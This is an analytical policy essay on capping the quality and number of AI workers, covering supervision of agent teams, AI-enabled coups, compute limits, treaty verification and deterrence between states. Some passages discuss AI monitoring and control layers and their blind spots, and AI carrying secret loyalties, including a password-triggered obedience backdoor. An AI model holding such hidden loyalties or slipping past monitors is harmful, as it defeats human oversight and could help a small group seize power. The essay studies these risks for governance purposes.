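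It is unclear how strongly failures are correlated among real copies of a model. According to TinyFish, the International AI Safety Report of 2026 acknowledges that agents built on the same model may fail together, but does not quantify the risk. TinyFish also describes an analysis of more than 1,600 agent runs, in which systems with a separate external verifier had only 15.6 percent fewer failures than systems whose agents only reviewed one another.

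One precaution is to use models from different developers as workers and supervisors. A cap might make this easier, because if several developers have reached the permitted level, a company loses little quality by using all of their models. Without a cap, it has to give some of the work to a model that isn't the best available. But developers train on much of the same text, and sometimes on one another's output, so different models may still share blind spots.

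### Checking a proof that nobody could read

The 11-day project to produce a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how little supervision some work needs. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Tianyi Peng, the one researcher who directed the agents, gave occasional high-level mathematical instructions, such as to finish a particular theorem soon. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. Other agents usually checked each intermediate statement before work on its proof began, and caught several false ones early.

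The agents generated about 6 billion tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 300,000 hours, or 150 working years, to read them. Mathematicians can trust the result anyway, because Lean checked every step, two independent programs repeated the check, and one of them confirmed that the agents had proved the right statement. The Next Web reports that Kevin Buzzard, who leads the human project to formalise the same theorem, compiled the code himself. People only have to check one line and trust the checking programs, however many agents did the work.

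Anthropic has since repeated the work without the researcher. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a new run in which one lead agent and 999 helpers reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, using a third as many tokens as the first team. They started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 results from the earlier project, so they had more guidance than the first team. A person watching the whole run would have had an average of 1.7 minutes for each agent.

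Anthropic supervised the agents' conduct separately, because a correct proof doesn't show that they behaved well while writing it. Each agent worked in a closed environment without internet access. A program checked every command and file edit before it took effect, and another monitor reviewed everything the team did. Martin doesn't consider any single layer of defence sufficient for a team of agents.

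Most work has no equivalent of Lean. Checking a diagnosis, a contract or a military plan requires human judgement, and the facts that show whether it was right often emerge much later. An assessor could estimate what share of a planned AI workforce will do work that a computer can check, and apply the two-hour calculation only to the rest.

### People who can refuse

Human staff also limit what their superiors can do. Officials, soldiers and employees can refuse an order, carry it out slowly or tell a journalist. If AI workers replace everyone except 10,000 supervisors in an organisation of 10 million people, the number of potential whistleblowers falls from 10 million to 10,000.

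In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that even dictators need other people's cooperation, and argue that advanced AI could remove that need. A very small group, or one person, might then be able to seize power even in an established democracy. Chan and colleagues likewise warn that automating important functions of the state could reduce the human support that a takeover requires.

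Suppose a coup needs 100 officers to obey, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of refusing and raising the alarm. The chance that all 100 obey is 0.95^100, about 0.6 percent. If AI that always obeys the plotters replaces 90 of the officers, the chance that everyone obeys rises to 0.95^10, about 60 percent.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar mostly have in mind AI that is more capable than people, but only one of the three dangers they describe depends on that.

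| Danger | AI that the plotters need | Effect of a human-level cap |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders replace staff with AI loyal only to them | As good as the staff it replaces | Almost none |
| Developers build in a secret loyalty | Good enough to pass tests and act later | Small, unless capped AI is easier to inspect |
| A few people have sole access to superhuman strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design | Superhuman | Removes the superhuman abilities, but not sole access to a large workforce |

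Replacing staff is the clearest case, because the soldiers and officials who might refuse an order are ordinary people, and AI at their level is good enough to take their places. Replacing soldiers also requires robots, and few suitable ones exist, so officials could lose their ability to obstruct a coup years before soldiers do. But plotters wouldn't need to replace a whole army. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way.

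Human spies and conspirators have long hidden their loyalties, so a secret loyalty doesn't seem to require more than human ability. A crude version, in which a system obeys anyone who gives it a certain password, needs very little intelligence. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry that secretly loyal AI could pass its loyalty on to the systems it helps build, and that some of those systems might end up in the armed forces.

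The cap helps most against a small group with sole access to superhuman abilities. But a minister who alone controlled a million expert-level AI workers could still plan, write propaganda and watch opponents on a scale no rival could match. Whether that is enough for a coup probably depends on how many AI workers the opponents have.

Copies of an AI model behave alike, which can help or hinder a coup. A plotter who needs 100 human helpers can look for 100 willing people among thousands. If every copy of a model reliably refuses unlawful orders, the plotter won't find one that will help. But whoever controls the model's training can remove the refusal from all copies with one update. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI companies audit their models for secret loyalties and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, so that no single developer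 controls all those systems.

### How capped AI could be easier to supervise

If the 10 million AI workers are all copies of one model, supervisors can pool the two hours they have for each worker instead of studying each one separately. The combined 20 million hours would let 10,000 people study the model full time, more closely than any employer has ever examined a human employee. Auditors can also put a copy through the same situation 1,000 times, change one detail and see whether its behaviour changes. Their findings apply to every copy, at least until different memories, tools or colleagues lead some copies to act differently.

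Individual decisions by capped AI should also be easier to audit. An expert with enough time can work out whether a capped system's legal opinion or circuit design makes sense, but nobody may be able to judge the work of a much better system. If Conjecture's Cognitive Emulation worked as planned, the expert could also follow the reasoning step by step.

AI already helps people review the work of other AI. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey of developers in which 79 percent used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25 percent used it to decide which changes deserved the most attention. Still, 89 percent checked whether AI comments on the pull requests they reviewed were valid.

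A supervision plan could combine these methods. Suppose AI monitors examine all 10 billion tasks and flag one in 1,000. People can then spend two hours reviewing each of the 10 million flagged tasks. They would have somewhat less time for each if they reserved a tenth of their time for a random sample of unflagged tasks, which would show roughly how much the monitors miss. Monitors and workers are less likely to overlook the same faults if they are different models. This would be serious supervision, but it would still be poor at stopping a rare disaster that the monitors failed to recognise.

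Supervision would also depend on supervisors staying competent. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, who found that developers learning a new programming library with AI understood it less well and became worse at reading and debugging code. People who rely on AI to explain the work of other AIs may gradually lose the ability to tell when the explanations are wrong.

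A regulator could instead require a minimum amount of human attention for each AI worker. With one supervisor for every 100 AI workers, each AI worker would get 20 hours of supervision a year, and the 10,000 supervisors could oversee only 1 million AI workers. The operators would have to train 90,000 more people before they could use the other 9 million, so the rule would in effect limit the number of AI workers.

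## Setting limits on computing power and the number of AI workers

Requiring human attention for each AI worker indirectly limits the number of AI workers. Governments could also limit the workforce directly, or limit something it needs, such as chips. The size of the workforce depends on effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by efficiency and can be expressed as a number of AI workers. Most proposed limits apply only to computing power.

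| Limit on | What it slows | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Total chips | Growth of the workforce through hardware | Better software |
| Computing for running AI, per operator | The largest single workforces | Growth in the number of operators |
| Effective compute | Growth through hardware and software | Efficiency gains that operators hide |
| Running speed | Work that has to happen in sequence | Work that many copies can share |
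| Robot production | Factories, construction and armies | Research, office work and hacking |
| Yearly growth of any of these | Sudden jumps | Steady growth, which still compounds |

A chip limit has to specify a unit, because one new chip can do the work of several old ones. Counting arithmetic operations is better than counting chips, but better memory and links between chips could still allow the AI workforce to grow. In the latest year of Epoch AI's figures, these improvements could have allowed it to grow 1.8-fold (4.6 / 2.6) under a freeze on arithmetic alone.

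A limit on the number of AI workers per operator does little to slow economic transformation, since 100 operators with 100,000 AI workers each can still run 10 million. The limit would do more to prevent a coup, because no single minister or company could command millions of AI workers. The rule would have to count all AI workers under common control, or a company could evade it by splitting into subsidiaries.

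Speed limits matter for work in which each step depends on the one before. A thousand hours of such thinking, done day and night, takes six weeks at human speed but four days at ten times that speed.

Limits on robots are harder to escape through software because someone has to build each robot. If a treaty held production at 10 million robots a year, making the 860 million that could match the hours of the world's workers would take 86 years, and robots would wear out in the meantime. But AI could still direct human workers, which might raise physical output about eightfold.

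### Five years with no new chips

Suppose, for illustration, that each year the number of chips of a given type doubles and efficiency triples. A workforce that starts at 10 million AI workers then grows as follows.

| Year | No limit | Chips frozen | Computing allowed if the workforce must stay at 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 million | 10 million | 100% |
| 1 | 60 million | 30 million | 33% |
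| 2 | 360 million | 90 million | 11% |
| 3 | 2.2 billion | 270 million | 3.7% |
| 4 | 13 billion | 810 million | 1.2% |
| 5 | 78 billion | 2.4 billion | 0.4% |

Without a limit on computing power, the AI workforce grows sixfold a year, or 7,776-fold in five years. If chips are frozen, it still grows threefold a year, or 243-fold in five years, and the time 10,000 supervisors can give each AI worker falls from two hours a year to 30 seconds. To hold the workforce constant, regulators would have to cut permitted computing to 1/243 of its starting level over those five years.

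Under the freeze, the AI workforce would take about 8.2 years instead of five to reach 78 billion. Stopping chip production completely would delay growth further, but even that wouldn't shrink the workforce. If a quarter of the remaining chips wore out each year, the 24 percent left after five years could run 58 times as many AI workers as all the chips could at the start.

Current estimates of efficiency growth are mostly higher than threefold a year. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put gains in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold. Epoch AI's figures for the price of a given level of AI performance imply a 13-fold fall each year. If efficiency rises by a factor of *e* each year and the workforce may grow by a factor of *m*, the share of the original computing that regulators can allow after *t* years is

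(*m* / *e*)^*t*

| Efficiency gain per year | Workforce growth in five years, chips frozen | Computing allowed for a constant workforce | Computing allowed if the workforce may double each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (illustration) | 243-fold | 0.4% | 13% |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 7,776-fold | 0.013% | 0.4% |
| 13-fold (Epoch AI, prices) | 371,000-fold | 0.0003% | 0.009% |

The figure in the bottom row is almost certainly too high here, because it includes savings from cheaper hardware, which wouldn't help operators who can't add chips. The sixfold estimate could also be too high if running costs fall more slowly than training costs. Freezing the number of chips would slow software research, which needs chips for experiments, although automated researchers might speed it up again. But even if efficiency improved much more slowly, at 50 percent a year, the AI workforce would still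 grow 7.6-fold in five years despite the freeze.

The illustrative doubling of chips is also slower than the recent trend of 2.5-fold to 3.3-fold growth a year. Faster chip growth makes a freeze more valuable because the freeze prevents more growth.

### Three proposals that limit different things

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, has published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval for runs above 10^22, and ban further training of existing models beyond 10^23 operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. The treaty would therefore stop progress well before human level,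 because Scher and colleagues want to stop before AI can automate AI research.

Under the draft treaty, companies could keep running existing models. Its only direct limit on quantity is optional, and would let a council led by the United States and China restrict yearly chip production to replacements and modest expansion. This is meant to prevent a country from stockpiling chips, leaving the treaty and racing to superintelligence, not to slow the economy.

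The draft also restricts research on better AI chips and on ways to develop general AI with far less computing power. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but consider it unavoidable. They use an older estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. The draft would put clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, under monitoring. If research continued at the old pace, inspectors would need to lower that limit to about 0.6 of an H100-equivalent after three years (16 / 27) to get the same protection. A single discovery could bring a large part of that reduction at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing required by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at that pace.

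These research restrictions would also slow growth in the number of AI workers, but they don't clearly cover software that runs an existing model with less computing power. MIRI's treaty mainly caps quality, at a much lower level than "no better than a capable human".

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, since revised) proposes a hard cap on the computing used to train a neural network and a limit on how fast an AI system may compute while running. A system includes all connected networks and other software, so a large team of linked agents would count as one. The speed limit therefore restricts the team's total computing speed, which a cap on each agent would not, but it doesn't restrict the number of separate systems.

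Aguirre admits that efficiency gains could soon make a fixed limit useless. In image recognition, the computing power needed for a given level of performance fell 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a limit that allowed one system 10,000 AI workers today would allow it nearly a million in five years. Aguirre also thinks a computing limit would have to be quite low to stop AI that could badly disrupt society. The proposal therefore adds very strict legal liability for systems that are at once highly capable, general and autonomous, and in some cases makes executives personally liable. Developers could reduce their liability by leaving out one of the three properties, for example by building a capable, general system that can't act independently.

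Plan A is the only one of the three designed for a world that already has AI at the level of top experts. In *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026), the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Rodriguez and Cox explain that countries limit growth to one doubling a year through a cap-and-trade system for computing, in which governments issue a limited number of permits that holders can sell to one another. The proceeds fund a citizens' dividend, since only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37.

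To keep output from more than doubling each year, governments would have to cut permitted computing by a third every year if output grew in step with the AI workforce and efficiency tripled annually. Weak links would make output grow more slowly than the workforce, so the actual cut could be smaller. An annual doubling is still a very loose limit. It allows output to grow 32-fold in five years, with each year bringing as much growth as 35 ordinary years.

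| Proposal | Limit on quality | Limit on quantity | What can still grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | New training above 10^24 operations banned | Optional limit on yearly chip production | Use of existing models |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Cap on training, plus strict liability | Computing rate of each system | Number of separate systems |
| *AI 2040* | Pause at the level of top experts | Permits that hold growth to one doubling a year | Output, up to 32-fold in five years |

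### Why training thresholds miss capable models

A limit on the computing power used in training caps quality only if capable models need more than the limit allows. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A law that covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have missed these models, some of which advanced the frontier.

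According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, attributes much of the recent improvement to better algorithms and thinks a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss capable models. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June, which is also the Sanders and Casar bill's figure for "advanced AI". McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

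Lowering the threshold tenfold offsets about 2.1 years of progress if the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, and about 1.3 years if it falls sixfold. A regulator would therefore have to keep lowering the threshold, which would eventually cover many harmless models trained by small companies.

The disclosure could also weaken Plan A. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that publishing AI research under the plan is safe only if every cluster large enough to exploit it is monitored. By MIRI's figures, 16 H100s need about two years to perform 10^24 operations, so 1,600 could perform 10^26 in the same time. Those 1,600 chips would have cost about $50 million in 2025, which many companies and most governments could afford. A reply notes that Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's models, so the largest may have used more computation.

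One alternative is to measure the model itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Companies would agree not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but warns that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

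Even a perfect measure of this type would limit only quality, not the number of copies.

### Six weeks' delay and two or three days' effect

Some companies have begun to slow themselves down. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announcing that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

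In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that Anthropic's delay of a training run will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. The effect is small because Anthropic delayed only that run and continued its other research. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Plan A, and thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect.

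In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also proposes legislation that would, among other things, require companies to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly better model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland expects waiting periods to have more effect than the training delay, provided they apply to each improvement while AI takes over AI research.

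| Waiting period | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

The forecasts are very uncertain, but the difference makes sense because a company can work around one late training run, whereas a waiting period applies to each new model.

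None of these measures limits how many copies of existing models a company runs, and a related proposal would increase the number. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of an AI company's computing power that goes to improving AI capabilities. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent limit from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In their example, which uses a milder limit, capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 percent of computing power and serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent, which would give customers 2.7 times as many AI workers from the same chips.

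The limit also requires a definition of capabilities research that companies can't evade by renaming their projects. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) prefer a definition that covers some harmless work to one that misses useful capabilities research. Counting everything an AI company does would be simplest, but it would also restrict safety research and public access. For a human-level cap, the definition should include research that makes existing models cheaper to run, since this lets companies run more AI workers even if quality never improves.

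### Medicine, income and control of the permits

An effective quantity cap would have large economic costs. Suppose it reduced economic growth from 20 percent a year to 10 percent for five years. Output would then be 1.6 times its starting level instead of 2.5 times, or 35 percent less. If the government then lifted the cap and growth returned to 20 percent, the economy would remain about two years and five months behind where it would have been without the cap.

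Some patients could die waiting for treatments that the cap delays. If it delayed a drug that would save 50,000 lives a year by just one year, 50,000 people would die who could have lived. Amodei gives medicine, science and poverty reduction as reasons not to stop AI development altogether. An exemption for medical research could avoid much of this harm. If such research used 2 percent of permitted computing, regulators could let it grow fivefold, to 10 percent, by taking only 8 percentage points from other uses.

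Large companies might profit from a cap. If governments gave out permits in proportion to the chips each company already owned, five American companies would get 71 percent of them. Competitors couldn't expand and lower prices, so each permitted AI worker would stay very profitable. In the earlier growth example, the owner of a million $100,000 units would make $50 billion a year, compared with $10 billion at an ordinary return of 10 percent. Auctioning the permits would transfer most of the extra $40 billion to the public and let newcomers bid, though the richest companies could still outbid them.

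Whoever issues the permits would have a great deal of power. A government could deny AI workers to an opposition party's supporters or give its own security services an unlimited supply. *Keep the Future Human* compares government control of computing to nationalising it, but prefers such control to nationalising the most powerful AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty could help authoritarian governments, but reply that without it, perhaps one to ten people would control superintelligence. Their argument is strong if superintelligence is otherwise close, but weaker for a permit system that outlasts the danger. Public auctions, fixed rules and an expiry date would leave officials less room for favouritism.

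A country that limited only itself would also lose ground. If the United States froze its computing power while China's grew 2.5-fold a year, America's 7-to-1 lead would disappear in just over two years. Another reason Amodei gives for rejecting a pause is the danger that authoritarian states will build advanced AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international deal, but would resume if China were determined to race regardless.

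### Whether one cap makes the other unnecessary

Some supporters of quantity caps would see little need for a separate quality cap. *Keep the Future Human* argues that strict limits on the computing power used to train and run AI could probably prevent runaway superintelligence on their own. Such limits are easier to define than human intelligence, and they would restrict both the number of AI workers and the research that leads to better AI.

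But a limit on the number of AI workers doesn't limit how capable each one is. If a quota left OpenAI with 4,800 H100-equivalents, 1 percent of its 480,000, the company could run 35,000 human-level workers, by the earlier estimate, or a smaller number of far better ones. A quota would encourage the second choice, because companies that can't add workers will want better ones, and efficiency gains would help to train them.

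The opposite view, that a quality cap is enough, is fairly convincing for a cap as low as MIRI's, since the models of 2025 couldn't do most jobs unaided and more copies wouldn't have changed that. It is much less convincing for a cap at the level of top experts. Scher and colleagues themselves argue that once AI can automate AI research or cause a catastrophe, governments have to control how people run it as well as how they train it. For a cap at the level of the median worker, weak links might eventually slow growth without any quota, but perhaps only after decades of rapid change.

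People have more reason to cap quality if they mainly fear an AI nobody can control, and more reason to limit quantity if they mainly fear change too fast for institutions. Each cap also makes the other easier to maintain. If quality is fixed, an AI worker is a fairly stable unit, so regulators can test how much computing power it needs to do a standard set of jobs and adjust the quota each year. And if fewer AI researchers can run, knowledge of how to break the quality cap accumulates more slowly.

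## Verifying the limits and reducing the incentive to race

Few states will limit their own AI for long unless they can check that their rivals are doing the same. How well they can check depends on what their agreement limits.

| Limit on | What inspectors would examine | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Production, sales, owners and locations | Chips sold before the agreement |
| Robots | Factories and their output | A large number of sites |
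| Training | Computing used in each training run | Better methods need less computing |
| Computing for running AI | Power use and records of the work done | Wide margins of error |
| Number of AI workers | Computing for running AI, and how much each job takes | Efficiency changes every year |
| Quality | Test results, and whether the tested model is the one in use | Private use may differ from the test |

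Chips are the easiest to check because they are physical objects that come from a few manufacturers and use a lot of electricity. Quality is the hardest to check because a cap requires proof that a model can't exceed a certain level, and a test can only show that it reaches one. The same model may do better with more thinking time, better tools or a team of copies, and MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that even developers can't fully foresee such gains. Testing a company's public products also doesn't show how the company or an army runs its models in private.

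### What inspectors could establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into four claims that inspectors have to confirm:

- Operators used their chips in the way they declared.
- The declared models, data and code obey the rules.
- Known data centres did no other large-scale AI work.
- There are no large undeclared data centres or collections of chips.

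The system is about as reliable as its weakest check. If inspectors had a 90 percent chance of detecting a breach of any of the first three claims but only a 30 percent chance of detecting an undeclared data centre, they should spend any extra money first on searching for undeclared data centres.

Baker and colleagues describe six methods, each of which could in principle cover all four claims.

| Method | What it could establish | How ready it is | What it may miss |
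|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Which models, data and code a chip ran | Some chips have them, but they aren't secure enough | Work on chips whose security has failed |
| Network taps | Whether data passing between chips fits the declared work | Needs new equipment | Work that involves little communication between chips |
| Sensors for power and heat | Whether total chip use fits the declared work | Needs new equipment and methods | Anything within the margin of error |
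| Whistleblower programmes | Breaches that employees know about | Could start soon | Breaches known only to a few loyal people |
| Staff interviews | Whether employees' accounts agree | Could start soon | The same |
| National intelligence | Undeclared sites and activities | Already in use | Unclear, and other states can't easily check the findings |

If each of the last three methods had an independent 50 percent chance of revealing a breach, together they would miss one breach in eight. Under the same assumption, all six methods together would miss one in 64.

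Whistleblower programmes and interviews will become less useful as AI replaces staff. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its 2023 model GPT-4. If each had a 1 percent chance of reporting a breach, there would be a 94 percent chance that at least one did (1 − 0.99^287). With 30 people, the chance would be 26 percent.

Governments and companies will also refuse inspections that reveal their secrets. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a way around this:

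1. Equipment in a data centre produces a short code for each model, dataset and program. The code doesn't reveal the contents, but different contents would give a different code.
2. The operator sends the encrypted material to a neutral data centre that both states helped to build and secure.
3. Computers there confirm that the codes match, then run the inspectors' tests.
4. Only the results leave the building.

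Harack and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about verifying limits on AI-enabled weapons, because armies won't let rivals examine them closely. States might develop network equipment and other external devices within months, but new security features in chips would take several years to spread.

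The two teams disagree somewhat about chips' existing security features. Harack and colleagues think these could allow a quick start, while Baker and colleagues expect determined states to be able to defeat them. The more cautious view seems right for an agreement between the United States and China, since both have highly capable intelligence agencies. If the existing chips had to be replaced, buying the equivalent of 17 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost about $500 billion, or roughly half a year's investment in AI infrastructure.

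Even a good verification system would leave small operations unchecked. Baker and colleagues consider only work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. By the earlier estimate for OpenAI, 3,000 H100s could run about 22,000 human-level AI workers. That is too few to affect a national economy much, but several times the research staff of a leading AI company. That number will rise as efficiency improves, which is one reason Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit can hold indefinitely. They expect states to need defences against whatever eventually gets past the limit.

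### Why each state is tempted to push ahead

Suppose two equally strong states, A and B, have agreed to a quality cap. Each can hold back or push ahead. Pushing ahead can mean adding chips, which the cap allows, or secretly building better AI, which it forbids. Higher numbers in the table are better, and A's number comes first.

| | B holds back | B pushes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
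| **A pushes ahead** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gains a point by pushing ahead, whatever the other does, so both push ahead and get 2, although both would prefer 3.

Inspections can change the result. If inspectors have a chance *p* of catching A early enough for B to catch up, pushing ahead alone is worth 4 − 2*p* to A. Holding back is worth 3, so A does better by holding back if *p* is above 50 percent.

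Fear of losing control of AI can also change the incentive to race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assume in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that racing to superintelligence carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe for everyone. Suppose each state that builds better AI adds an independent risk of that size, and that a catastrophe leaves both states with −*C* points instead of the payoffs in the table.

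- If *C* is below about 2.7, both states still push ahead.
- If *C* is between 2.7 and 4.7, each holds back only if it expects the other to.
- If *C* is above 4.7, each holds back whatever the other does.

Roussel and colleagues also find that when one state is ahead, it may pause out of caution while the weaker state races to overtake it. They find that racing is more attractive when states are confident that superintelligence is possible, and when the winner gains more at the loser's expense. The AI advances of 2026 have probably increased that confidence.

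Adding chips to run more human-level AI carries much less of this shared risk, so fear does little to discourage it. The original table still applies to chips, and restraint depends on inspections or on making a lead less valuable.

### How growth and detection time determine the gain

Suppose A and B each run 10 million AI workers and have also agreed to a quantity cap. A secretly starts to expand. Inspectors take *D* months to notice and B takes *L* months to respond. If A's workforce doubles every *T* months, its lead by then is

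2^((*D* + *L*) / *T*)

If B takes six months to notice and three more to respond, and A's workforce doubles every nine months (about the recent rate for new AI computing power), A will have 20 million workers to B's 10 million. If B took a total of three months to notice and respond, A would have 12.6 million.

| Doubling time | Lead after 3 months | Lead after 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.1 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |
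| 12 months | 1.2 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 9 months | 1.3 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 3 months | 2 to 1 | 8 to 1 |

If growth becomes twice as fast, inspection and response have to become twice as fast to keep the lead the same.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a pause in AI quality. The state with the better AI is safe only if it can detect a breach and respond before the follower catches up. If chips keep accumulating during the pause, catching up takes less and less time. Suppose catching up would take 12 months with today's computing power, and computing power grows 2.5-fold a year. Catching up would then take 4.8 months after one year and 1.9 months after two. A system that needs six months to detect and respond would be fast enough for only the first nine months of the agreement. The states would have to keep speeding up inspections, agree on an early end date or add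 other safeguards. A limit on chips would help, because only better software could then shorten the catch-up time.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that under nearly continuous monitoring, a state would have to achieve something decisive within perhaps hours of breaking the agreement. Human-level AI couldn't build an army in that time, though it might carry out a serious cyber attack.

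### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

States that don't trust inspections might threaten each other's AI projects instead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) and call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They expect a major power to sabotage any rival project that could lead to total dominance, and think the threat of sabotage could keep all sides from starting one. Responses would escalate from covert sabotage and cyber attacks to physical attacks on data centres. The main red line is a large group of AIs doing AI research without people.

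The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which any attacker expects devastating retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets out the difference. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike destroys the enemy's whole arsenal, *D* the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* the cost of the attempt. Striking pays only if the prize is worth more than

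(*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) / π

With *I* at 1 and *D* at 100, the prize has to be worth 910 if π is 10 percent, but only about 12 if π is 90 percent. In a race to AI that gives the winner complete dominance, the loser can't retaliate afterwards, so it has a reason to act first. Chan and colleagues also warn that the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke pre-emptive action. If a human-level cap held, nuclear retaliation would probably remain possible, and there would be much less reason to act first.

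Critics doubt that MAIM would work. MIRI objects that AI research becomes automated gradually, so there may be no clear moment to act. It also argues that sabotage would probably delay a project rather than end it. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. A delay may not deter a government that thinks its survival is at stake. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if data centres were well protected against covert sabotage and cyber attacks, only the threat of missiles would remain, and that situation would be dangerously unstable.

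Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the danger comes from the race itself, and that rivals would consider sabotage even if no one had named the strategy. They expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that red lines don't have to be precise. American generals have threatened nuclear retaliation for sufficiently destructive cyber attacks without defining which attacks would qualify, and no rival has shut down the US power grid.

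That comparison is imperfect because everyone would notice a blackout, while a company could automate its research without outsiders knowing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes this its central objection to MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage would push states to accept inspections. MIRI considers this argument circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

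### A build-up of chips and a jump in quality

MIRI would move the red lines to chip manufacturing and large concentrations of computing power, which rivals can see much earlier. A chip build-up gives them time to protest, impose sanctions or expand their own supply. But if the build-up is gradual, the threat of sabotage is less believable. If a state adds 10 percent to its AI workforce every month, the workforce doubles in just over seven months, yet no single month's increase seems worth a war. An agreed ceiling, such as 12 million AI workers, would at least give rivals a definite point to respond to.

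A sudden jump in quality has the opposite problem. Rivals might well be frightened enough to attack, but they might not find out about the jump until it was too late.

On balance, a slow build-up seems easier to deter, mainly because rivals have milder responses that they would actually use. Not every rival has the same options. China has roughly a tenth of the world's AI computing power and couldn't quickly match an American expansion, so it would be more likely to restrict rare earth exports.

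### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China are still far from agreeing to any of these limits. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing. By late September the countries had held their first AI dialogue, although Trump was rejecting guardrails in public, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

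Xi's state visit to Washington that month produced written commitments. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. They establish a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange due in November, and promise a communication channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. An incident channel could help a government find out whether a rival's AI has malfunctioned or is attacking on orders. It might shorten the response to a breach, but it wouldn't help anyone detect one.

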